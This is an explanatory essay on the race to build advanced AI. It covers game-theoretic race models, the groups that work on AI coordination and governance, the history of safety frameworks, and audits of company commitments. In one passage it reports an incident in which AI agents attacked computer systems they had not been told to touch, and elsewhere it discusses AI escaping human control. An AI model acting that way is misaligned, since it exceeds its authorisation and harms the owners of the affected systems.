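# Organisations that put AGI coordination and governance measures into practice, and their track records

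## The race to build advanced AI and the organisations that try to govern it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals are trying to build it. Many people inside these companies worry that the work is advancing faster than their ability to control the results. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies signed a statement of this concern, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone at once. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop such tools.

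Developers or states are in a race when each moves faster than it would choose to alone, for fear that others will get ahead. Testing groups, industry associations, protest movements, authors of draft laws, government institutes and organisers of talks between rival countries try to slow or regulate the race, and a small number of philanthropists pay for much of their work. Other organisations work to block these efforts.

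### Why two companies that prefer care can end up racing

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each about to build a more powerful model. Each can be careful, which means testing for months and being ready to hold the model back, or it can be fast. A higher number means the company values that result more.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
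| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 3 points by being careful too and 4 by racing, because speed wins customers, talent and perhaps a lasting lead. If B races, A gets 1 point by being careful and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both finish with 2 points when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because A would still gain a point by racing even if it were certain that B would be careful.

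The payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5 because courts make the fast company pay for accidents, customers avoid its product, or a badly built model could harm its own maker. A then does best to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2.5), but still does best to race if B races (2 against 1). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the companies reach depends on what each expects the other to do. This game is known as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a "trust dilemma" and argues that a race between states to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has this form because of the dangers involved.

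If p is the probability A assigns to B being careful, care is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A, or 1 + 2p, and speed is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. A therefore does better with care only if p is above two thirds. With the original payoff of 4 instead of 2.5, speed is worth 2 + 2p, which is 1 more than care at every value of p.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) worked out the general version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three were at OpenAI. Besides trust, they name four things that make cooperation more likely: a bigger gain when both companies cooperate, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result when both defect. In the example, moving any one of these by half a point (3 up to 3.5, 1 up to 1.5, 2.5 down to 2, or 2 down to 1.5) lowers the trust A needs from two thirds to one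 half.

When the lone racer gets only 2.5, evidence can be enough. If an inspector inside B tells A that B is running its tests, p rises, and once it passes the threshold, being careful is in A's own interest. When the lone racer gets 4, the inspector's report doesn't change A's best choice, so the payoffs have to change. Suppose a law fines any company that skips its tests 1.5. Racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and racing together falls from 2 to 0.5, so care is the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither company has to trust the other. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect if it were certain, but if inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be above 2. Enforcement therefore needs information too, which is one reason proposals for AI laws tend to include auditors.

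People disagree about which payoffs describe the real race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present a table almost identical to the one here, except that the lone careful player gets 0 instead of 1, as the view of those who want to race. They reject this view, arguing that racing increases the danger to the winner too, through AI that escapes control, misuse, and wars that rivals start to keep the leader from finishing. They also doubt that the winner would gain the dominance over everyone else that accounts for most of the payoff of 4.

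Both versions simplify considerably. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can be more or less careful, that they may cut corners unintentionally, and that rivals often cannot tell whether anyone is keeping an agreement. Their analysis also assumes at least a moderate reward for being first, which not every market offers. More hopefully, real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of later retaliation discourages cheating. This deterrent weakens if AI progresses so quickly that a single lead decides the race.

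Checking on rivals is harder in AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Satellites can see enrichment plants and missile sites, but dangerous AI work looks much like harmless AI work, as Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues noted in *Artificial General Intelligence*, their account of a 2018 strategy meeting. In the formal model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities.

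### AGI, pausing and pacing

Researchers and companies share a rough idea of AGI but disagree on what counts as reaching it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test psychologists give people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a higher standard, the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises decision-makers to replace the idea of a single threshold with a family of related concepts.

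The definition of AGI can have financial consequences. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments were due to stop once AGI arrived. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), the two companies removed that provision in April 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing for a new model, GPT-6 Astra, by welcoming the audience to the "AGI era", and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

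Outside testers were less sure than OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, when run with special software, but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up. The organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each use a definition fitted to their own plans. A rule that takes effect "at AGI" therefore gives developers a say in when it starts.

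A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The group is small. A 2017 survey by the risk researcher Seth Baum counted 45 projects that aimed at AGI, but only OpenAI and DeepMind were major projects that stated this goal.

A governance measure is a rule, standard, body or check that constrains how AI is developed, whether or not rivals agree to it. Anthropic adopted one in September 2026 when it decided to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. A coordination measure is an arrangement under which rivals change their behaviour on the understanding that others will too. A joint limit on how fast all the leading companies may advance would be one, but it would be legally awkward because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. A single statute can be both if each company accepts it only because it binds the rest.

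A pause stops frontier training for a time, while pacing lets training continue but slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, made the pause a public demand in 2023 with an open letter. The term "pacing" entered general use with *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks the 2023 letter came too early, because that year's models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

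Amodei (2026) still opposes a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published two months later. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are large, and that safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. The rest of the case for pacing over pausing does depend on that point. A pause is also easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a training run has stopped, while judging whether a company has taken enough time requires an agreed definition of "enough".

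### Who does what

The field was small when it began. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, hosted yearly meetings on AGI strategy in the late 2010s. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, lists 53 participants at the June 2019 meeting, including staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain as well as academics and charity workers. Most of today's kinds of organisation were represented there, but groups that test frontier models, government institutes that do the same, and street campaigns hardly existed yet.

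| Kind | Examples | Leading people | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | METR; Apollo Research | Beth Barnes (founder of METR); Marius Hobbhahn (co-founder of Apollo) | Test models for dangerous abilities, inspect company practice, publish the findings |
| Industry bodies | Frontier Model Forum; Partnership on AI | Chris Meserole (the Forum's first executive director) | Get rivals to share safety information and settle on common practices |
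| Campaign groups | Future of Life Institute; PauseAI; ControlAI | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Joep Meindertsma; Andrea Miotti | Use letters, protests and contact with politicians to build demand for limits |
| Groups that draft laws | Encode; Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Sneha Revanur; Dan Hendrycks | Write bill text, find legislators to sponsor it, defend it in hearings |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Ian Hogarth (first chair of the UK institute) | Test models on behalf of the state and advise ministers and agencies |
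| Dialogue organisers | Foresight Institute; Concordia AI; International Dialogues on AI Safety | Allison Duettmann; Brian Tse; the scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao | Bring together experts from rival companies and countries |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy); Survival and Flourishing Fund | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn | Pay for research, evaluation, policy work and advocacy |
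| Frontier developers | Anthropic; OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Dario Amodei; Sam Altman; Demis Hassabis | Write their own safety policies, admit evaluators, lobby over rules |
| Opponents of such measures | Andreessen Horowitz; Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks | Argue, lobby and spend on elections to keep rules few |

These categories overlap. The Future of Life Institute has run petitions, given research grants and sent people to the Foresight meetings. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, attended the 2018 meeting under the institute's name and is also one of the field's main donors.

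Evaluators mainly supply information. Amodei's plan calls for them to be "embedded" in AI companies. A team from a body such as METR would get continuing, employee-like access to a company, check that it follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. He borrows the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This arrangement is weak because the company grants the access. Government institutes have a state's authority behind them, but they too have relied heavily on developers' consent.

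An industry body can write standards that no single company would adopt alone, but its members may not keep to them. Askell and colleagues' paper compares how this has worked in older industries. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Researchers generally judge the nuclear body the more successful, and a likely reason is that it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. Google DeepMind has called for an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI, and Hassabis linked that idea to Amodei's plan when he endorsed the plan, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported. The nuclear case raises the question of who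 would enforce such a body's standards.

Campaign groups and people who draft bills try to change the incentives to rush AI development. Campaigns make rushing unpopular with voters or a company's own staff, while statutes impose fines and reporting duties. Both depend on politicians, and a national law applies only to companies within its jurisdiction, so it can leave the race between countries unchanged.

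Dialogue organisers work on that gap, mostly through what diplomats call Track II, unofficial talks between experts from rival states that prepare or supplement official ones. In 2018 the Foresight group advised starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to build habits and channels for the harder ones. A year later Brian Tse, then at Oxford, led a session on China that found no existing mechanism for Chinese and foreign developers to work together on reducing risk. Tse proposed an initiative to create one, and later founded Concordia AI in Beijing, which does this kind of work.

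AI companies are the hardest organisations to classify because they compete to build advanced AI and also propose ways to govern it. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". The company adopts a responsible practice, recruits join because of it, and he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He writes that those employers then almost always take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

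When Amodei published his plan in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed it. Altman added that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fairly set out the main reasons people give for opposing efforts to slow or regulate AI. The best known concerns China. If the first state with AGI can dominate the others, a democracy that slows down risks its survival. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology poses, and the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Others argue that delay postpones cures and economic growth, or that safety researchers learn most from the newest models and would gain little if development of them slowed.

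Some critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow according to Fudenberg and Koh, also object that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already on top. Sacks and some commentators questioned Amodei's motives on similar grounds, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's own text gives the suspicion some support, because he presents coordinated pacing as a way for developers to gain time without giving up their commercial advantage. The leader would therefore give up less than the followers, though that does not make the plan wrong.

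Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with money from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, campaigns against strict AI rules in elections. Governments also objected to Amodei's plan. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump at first refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese complaint has some basis, since Amodei's proposals include restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. By the end of September, the White House had nonetheless published an accord with the companies that recommends steps like Amodei's.

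The argument for racing China rests on the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the claim that nobody can fine Beijing. If both are right, racing follows. Someone who accepts the same payoffs but thinks states can make verified agreements will oppose racing.

### Results, and who can claim them

An output is something an organisation produces, such as a test report, a letter or a draft bill, while an outcome is a change in what developers or governments do. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 open letter on autonomous weapons, which had 2,400 signatures, was an output, and a government renouncing such weapons would be an outcome. Annual reports tend to consist mostly of outputs because they are easy to count.

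OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators is closer to an outcome, though a weak one until the evaluators start work. Altman made it on the day Amodei's essay appeared, so Amodei may deserve some credit. But Altman said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Over the summer, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to touch, and METR had published an investigation. More than a thousand staff had signed the July statement. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned that same week, saying that AI firms put competition ahead of safety. Each of these may have contributed to the promise, or the incident alone may have been enough.

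An organisation's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and there is only one AI industry, so there is no control group. Dated records can narrow the possibilities, for instance by showing that a company had settled on a policy before a campaign began. They help less when an organisation's effect is to prevent something. If a developer drops a risky plan because it expects an evaluator to object, the public sees nothing, and the evaluator may not know either.

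Amodei writes that a company run on Anthropic's principles could make AI less risky overall than if the company had never existed. Testing this counterfactual claim would mean weighing the practices that other companies copied from Anthropic against the speed that Anthropic added to the race. Mowshowitz, looking at the same record, thinks running both races at once is "not a great deal".

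## What research on AI races predicts, and how putting measures in place differs

Much of the research on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016. In the model, competitors can choose any level of care, not only "careful" or "fast" as in the two-company game. Its most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors know how strong their rivals are. This bears directly on the work of evaluators, much of which is finding out how strong AI models are.

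### How the model works

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, whatever precautions the other teams took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

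A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a higher µ makes ability count for more relative to recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 10.

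Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They think AI researchers are close to the first case, because researchers know their budgets and staff but not how hard AI is or which route leads to it.

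Take two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that chance gives team A 1.5 and team B 1.1.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take every precaution. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.005, but it would also raise its chance of causing a disaster by 0.005, because the team would win half the time anyway. The team therefore gains nothing from the cut.

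If each team knows only its own capability, its best safety level is c / (en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams. Here that is half its capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.55. A wins by 0.75 to 0.55, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If both teams know both numbers, B sees that it is slightly behind and drops every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.1. A then has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to match that score, since 1.5 − 0.4 is also 1.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If B had drawn 0.3 instead, A could have taken every precaution and still won, and the risk would have been zero.

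Averaging over every possible draw gives the overall danger. The percentages below follow from the formulas in the report, with µ = 2 throughout.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

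More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Which of the other two columns is safer can change when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

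Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, share technology or agree on common aims, and steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage. They are more hesitant about secrecy, because teams that hide their knowledge may find it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

Their result is compatible with the two-company example, in which information made care the better choice, because the two situations differ. The inspector reported whether B was running its tests, while the teams in this model learn how strong a rival is and nothing about its precautions. The teams also choose only once, with no chance to respond. A typical evaluation report contains information about both a company's strength and its precautions.

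### Later models that disagree about information

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. The leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−md)), where d is its lead in score and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably a lead turns into victory. At m = 0 each state has an even chance. At m = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

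When capabilities are public, states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. The calming effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, because cutting corners then gains little. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that.

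They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs risky tests too, each side carries the full burden of its caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. This fits AI better than the original assumption, since several companies test and use frontier models at the same time.

Their best-known historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how much damage a false belief about a rival can do. It is weaker evidence for the model, which is about how much safety each side gives up rather than how many missiles it builds.

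The resulting advice depends on m, the decisiveness of the race, which nobody can measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest treating confidence in fast progress as a sign that m is high. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, and warned that hype might make states race for no reason. In 2026 the president of OpenAI announced an "AGI era". By their indicator, the race has become more decisive and closer to the range where publishing capabilities does harm.

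Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite view of secrecy, mainly because their firms can respond to each other over time. A firm in their model holds back because it expects its rival to race if it doesn't. This deters racing only if the rival would find out soon enough. Suppose firms release models six months after building them, and safety research advances at half the top speed of capability research. A firm that secretly races then gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. If the risk of disaster is low, firms race however short the delay, and if it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long the delay. In between, restraint lasts only when the delay is below a limit. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay.

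In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did so too. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines what could prevent two such firms from stopping. In its model, each firm can stop only once and for good, and learns of the other's stop after a delay. If the delay is long, both may race until disaster strikes. If it is shorter, each is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. At middling levels of trust, partial transparency could therefore be worse than very little, because more transparency can at first prevent an early stop and makes one possible again only when detection is fast enough.

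*Who's Driving?*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Young (2025), models a more direct benefit of openness. Developers who share results add to a pool of knowledge that helps all of them, and the pool becomes more useful as more developers join. Young also proposes that developers register large training runs in advance, and that a developer lose access to the pool within 72 hours of a proven violation.

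An old result from the theory of repeated games is that cooperation lasts if each developer values the next round at no less than (D − C) / (D − P) of the present one, where D is the reward for cheating once, C the reward for cooperating and P the reward after cooperation collapses. With the payoffs of the two-company table (4, 3 and 2), that threshold is 0.5. Young's proof, which is only a sketch, relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move, yet Young also assumes that audits catch only 80% of cheating. If only these audits can reveal cheating, the threshold rises to 0.56 with an audit every round and to 0.83 with an audit every fourth round.

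### What the models leave out

The 2013 model and the model that includes luck contain no law, so nobody can fine a reckless team. Young includes sanctions, but a club of developers imposes them, and a developer can stay outside the club.

Each team in these models is also a single decision-maker. Real companies have staff who can object, resign or sign letters, and whom rivals would like to hire. The July 2026 statement on pacing had 1,386 signatures from such staff by mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A chief executive needs to keep these people in order to race, and can cite their views to justify slowing down.

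Politics enters these models mostly through the numbers that the modeller picks. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), states can regard losing control of superintelligence as far worse than losing the race. The paper finds that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough. Campaigns, advisers and rivals all influence what leaders believe about that cost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The paper by Roussel and colleagues is also partly political itself, since two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

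Verification is the largest gap. Most models assume what each side knows, or how quickly it finds out. In practice, someone has to negotiate access, protect trade secrets and decide what counts as a violation. Racing also tends to make developers more secretive, so the race itself affects how much information is available. Young admits that a developer could train a small model below the detection limit and then scale it up quickly. Young also lists rival blocs, new entrants and leaders who don't act rationally as weaknesses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players who learn about safety at a rate neither can change, and lists both assumptions as limitations.

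The models are still useful for showing which conditions matter and the direction of their effects, but they cannot predict what a particular company will do next year.

### How the work of putting measures in place differs

People who try to get a measure adopted work under different conditions from people who study it, even when both care about the same risk.

| | Research on a measure | Putting it in place |
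|---|---|---|
| Question | Under what conditions would this reduce the danger? | What will these companies or legislators accept, and by when? |
| Product | A model, a survey, a paper | A company policy, a signed pledge, a statute, an inspection |
| Audience | Other researchers and funders | Executives, lawyers, ministers, legislators and their staff |
| Timescale | Until the analysis is finished | Until the summit, the vote or the model release |
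| Compromise | Authors can state the strongest conclusion their evidence allows | The text changes until enough parties agree |
| Accountability | Reviewers and critics can expose an error | Signatories, regulators and voters live with the error |
| Test of success | Is it correct, and do others build on it? | Did anyone behave differently, and would they have done so anyway? |

Many people both do research and put measures in place, and an organisation can switch between the two within a year. The differences over compromise and success cause the most trouble. Researchers shouldn't weaken a claim to please a reader, but negotiators may have to weaken a clause to get an agreement. Good research can also change nothing, and a measure can be widely adopted even if no one has shown that it reduces risk.

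### Expert agreement in 2023 and company practice in 2026

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked experts what companies trying to build AGI should do (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and a majority agreed with every statement but one.

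Seven practices won the agreement of 98% of respondents:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- a risk assessment before release
- red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses
- safety restrictions on how customers may use a model
- monitoring of released systems
- audits of models by third parties
- internal review of research before publication

Companies already did much of this. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, risk assessment before release and red teaming were established practices in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were working on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind monitored how people used their systems. These practices remain routine, and the safety frameworks that companies have since published, which tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards, cover testing and restrictions on release.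 Outsiders cannot easily check internal review of research, because a paper that a company holds back leaves no public trace.

Third-party audits have changed most. As of 2023, OpenAI had let outsiders test GPT-4 before release and announced plans for audits, while the survey team found no similar statements from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By 2026, METR had published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for outside review of the company's risk reports, and in September the company decided to admit embedded evaluators.

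The survey deserves little credit for this. Schuett and colleagues took many of their statements from what companies already did or planned, so a high rating often meant approval of existing practice. About half of the respondents worked for AI companies, and they gave higher ratings than the academics did. The survey team chose people they considered leading experts and acknowledged a likely bias towards people they knew. They also suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. Nearly everyone can support "third-party audits" if the statement doesn't specify who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who may read the result.

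In the 2023 survey of experts, the lowest average ratings went to notifying other companies before a release (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability (0.6) and letting companies scrutinise each other (0.7). The first and third require rivals to deal with each other, and the second resembles what people now call pacing. Such ideas became central to the debate in 2026. The survey recorded which measures experts found acceptable at the time, but it was little help in predicting which ones a faster race would make urgent.

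### Safety frameworks from research paper to statute

The safety framework is the best example of a research idea that people have put into practice. Its history shows how an idea changes when new groups adopt it.

In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test models for extreme risks and let the results guide training and release. Co-author Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which was already working on a standard for such tests. In September the centre's evaluation team, which soon became the independent organisation METR, proposed "responsible scaling policies", in which each company would state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would stop scaling up or releasing models until the safeguards improved.

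The proposal turned the scientific question of whether a model is dangerous into a promise that a company could publish. This weakened the proposal somewhat, because the company would write the thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Some of the people behind the idea hoped legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum for later rules, and a voluntary pause was not one of their main aims. Other supporters had thought the proposal was a plan for regulation and were disappointed when it remained voluntary.

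Anthropic published the first policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company defined its own danger levels, so outsiders could no longer hold them all to one standard. Companies could also rewrite their policies when they wished. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The signatories included companies in China and the United Arab Emirates, far outside the group that had developed the idea. To suit all of them, the text let each company choose its own thresholds and gave nobody the power to penalise a company that did nothing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that have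 published a policy.

California then gave the idea legal force with SB 53, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. The law restored the penalty that the pledge lacked, but not the original idea's common standard or firm stopping point, because developers choose their own thresholds and the law does not say when training must stop.

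Schuett and colleagues described a similar path in 2023. In their simple model, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators turn the standards into law. Events mostly followed that order, except that a pledge at a diplomatic summit took the place of a technical standard. This may explain why the law requires companies to have a framework without saying how good it must be.

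### Whether the field needs more analysis

According to race theory, a company that promises to stop alone has reason to break that promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it loosened its policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it promises to do itself. A closer reading of the race literature when the first frameworks were written in 2023 might have led to that distinction earlier.

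Anthropic's old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The race models miss this problem because a team in them may hide its strength from rivals but never has a reason to misjudge its own model. Years of working under a real policy brought the problem to light, and it is a strong argument for having outsiders judge the tests.

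Practice also influences research. Fudenberg and Koh's two papers take their questions from public statements by Hassabis and Amodei, and the second paper appeared in the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing. The second paper gives evaluators a specific reason to ask for access to unreleased models. The dispute about information suggests that embedded evaluators might do better to report promptly on a company's precautions and to be more careful about ranking rivals by strength.

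There is still a serious case that the field does too much analysis. Nearly all the experts in the 2023 survey wanted third-party audits, but it took three more years and a serious incident before two of the leading companies agreed to give outsiders employee-like access. During that time, the field lacked people who could negotiate access, draft contracts and find legislators to sponsor a bill, and another paper on the value of audits would have contributed little. The race models have a similar problem. They differ over quantities such as decisiveness and enmity, which nobody knows how to measure, and much of the practical advice drawn from them in 2026 (build trust, share information, check on each other) resembles the advice from 2013.

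Acting too quickly also causes problems. Companies made the promise to stop scaling, one of the most ambitious parts of the early frameworks, before anyone had worked out how they could keep it while competing. The criticism therefore applies most clearly to general models and surveys of principles, and least to analysis that someone needs in order to write the next contract or clause. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* identified two questions of this kind in 2023: what a company should do when its tests reveal a dangerous capability, and whether several companies could pause together. Neither had a settled answer when Anthropic rewrote its policy nearly three years later.

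## Company promises checked against published conduct

Outsiders can compare a company's public promise with what the company publishes afterwards. They break the promise into indicators, small statements that a company either satisfies or doesn't, and give a point for each one they find enough public evidence for. The company's score is the share of the possible points it earned.

The main difficulty in checking company promises is deciding how much evidence is enough, and reasonable people disagree about it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, checked company policies against 42 practices that the British government had recommended. Fifteen researchers rated each practice from 0 to 2, and they published the spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own ratings and see how the totals changed.

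### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept these commitments, which are separate from the accord that the Trump White House published in 2026.

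Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first full audit in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the commitments' wording, and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the other 117, and the paper gives a reason for each final score.

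The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI's total came from these points:

| Commitment | Indicators OpenAI met | What Wang and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
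| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | A full account of the model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Help for citizens to understand AI |

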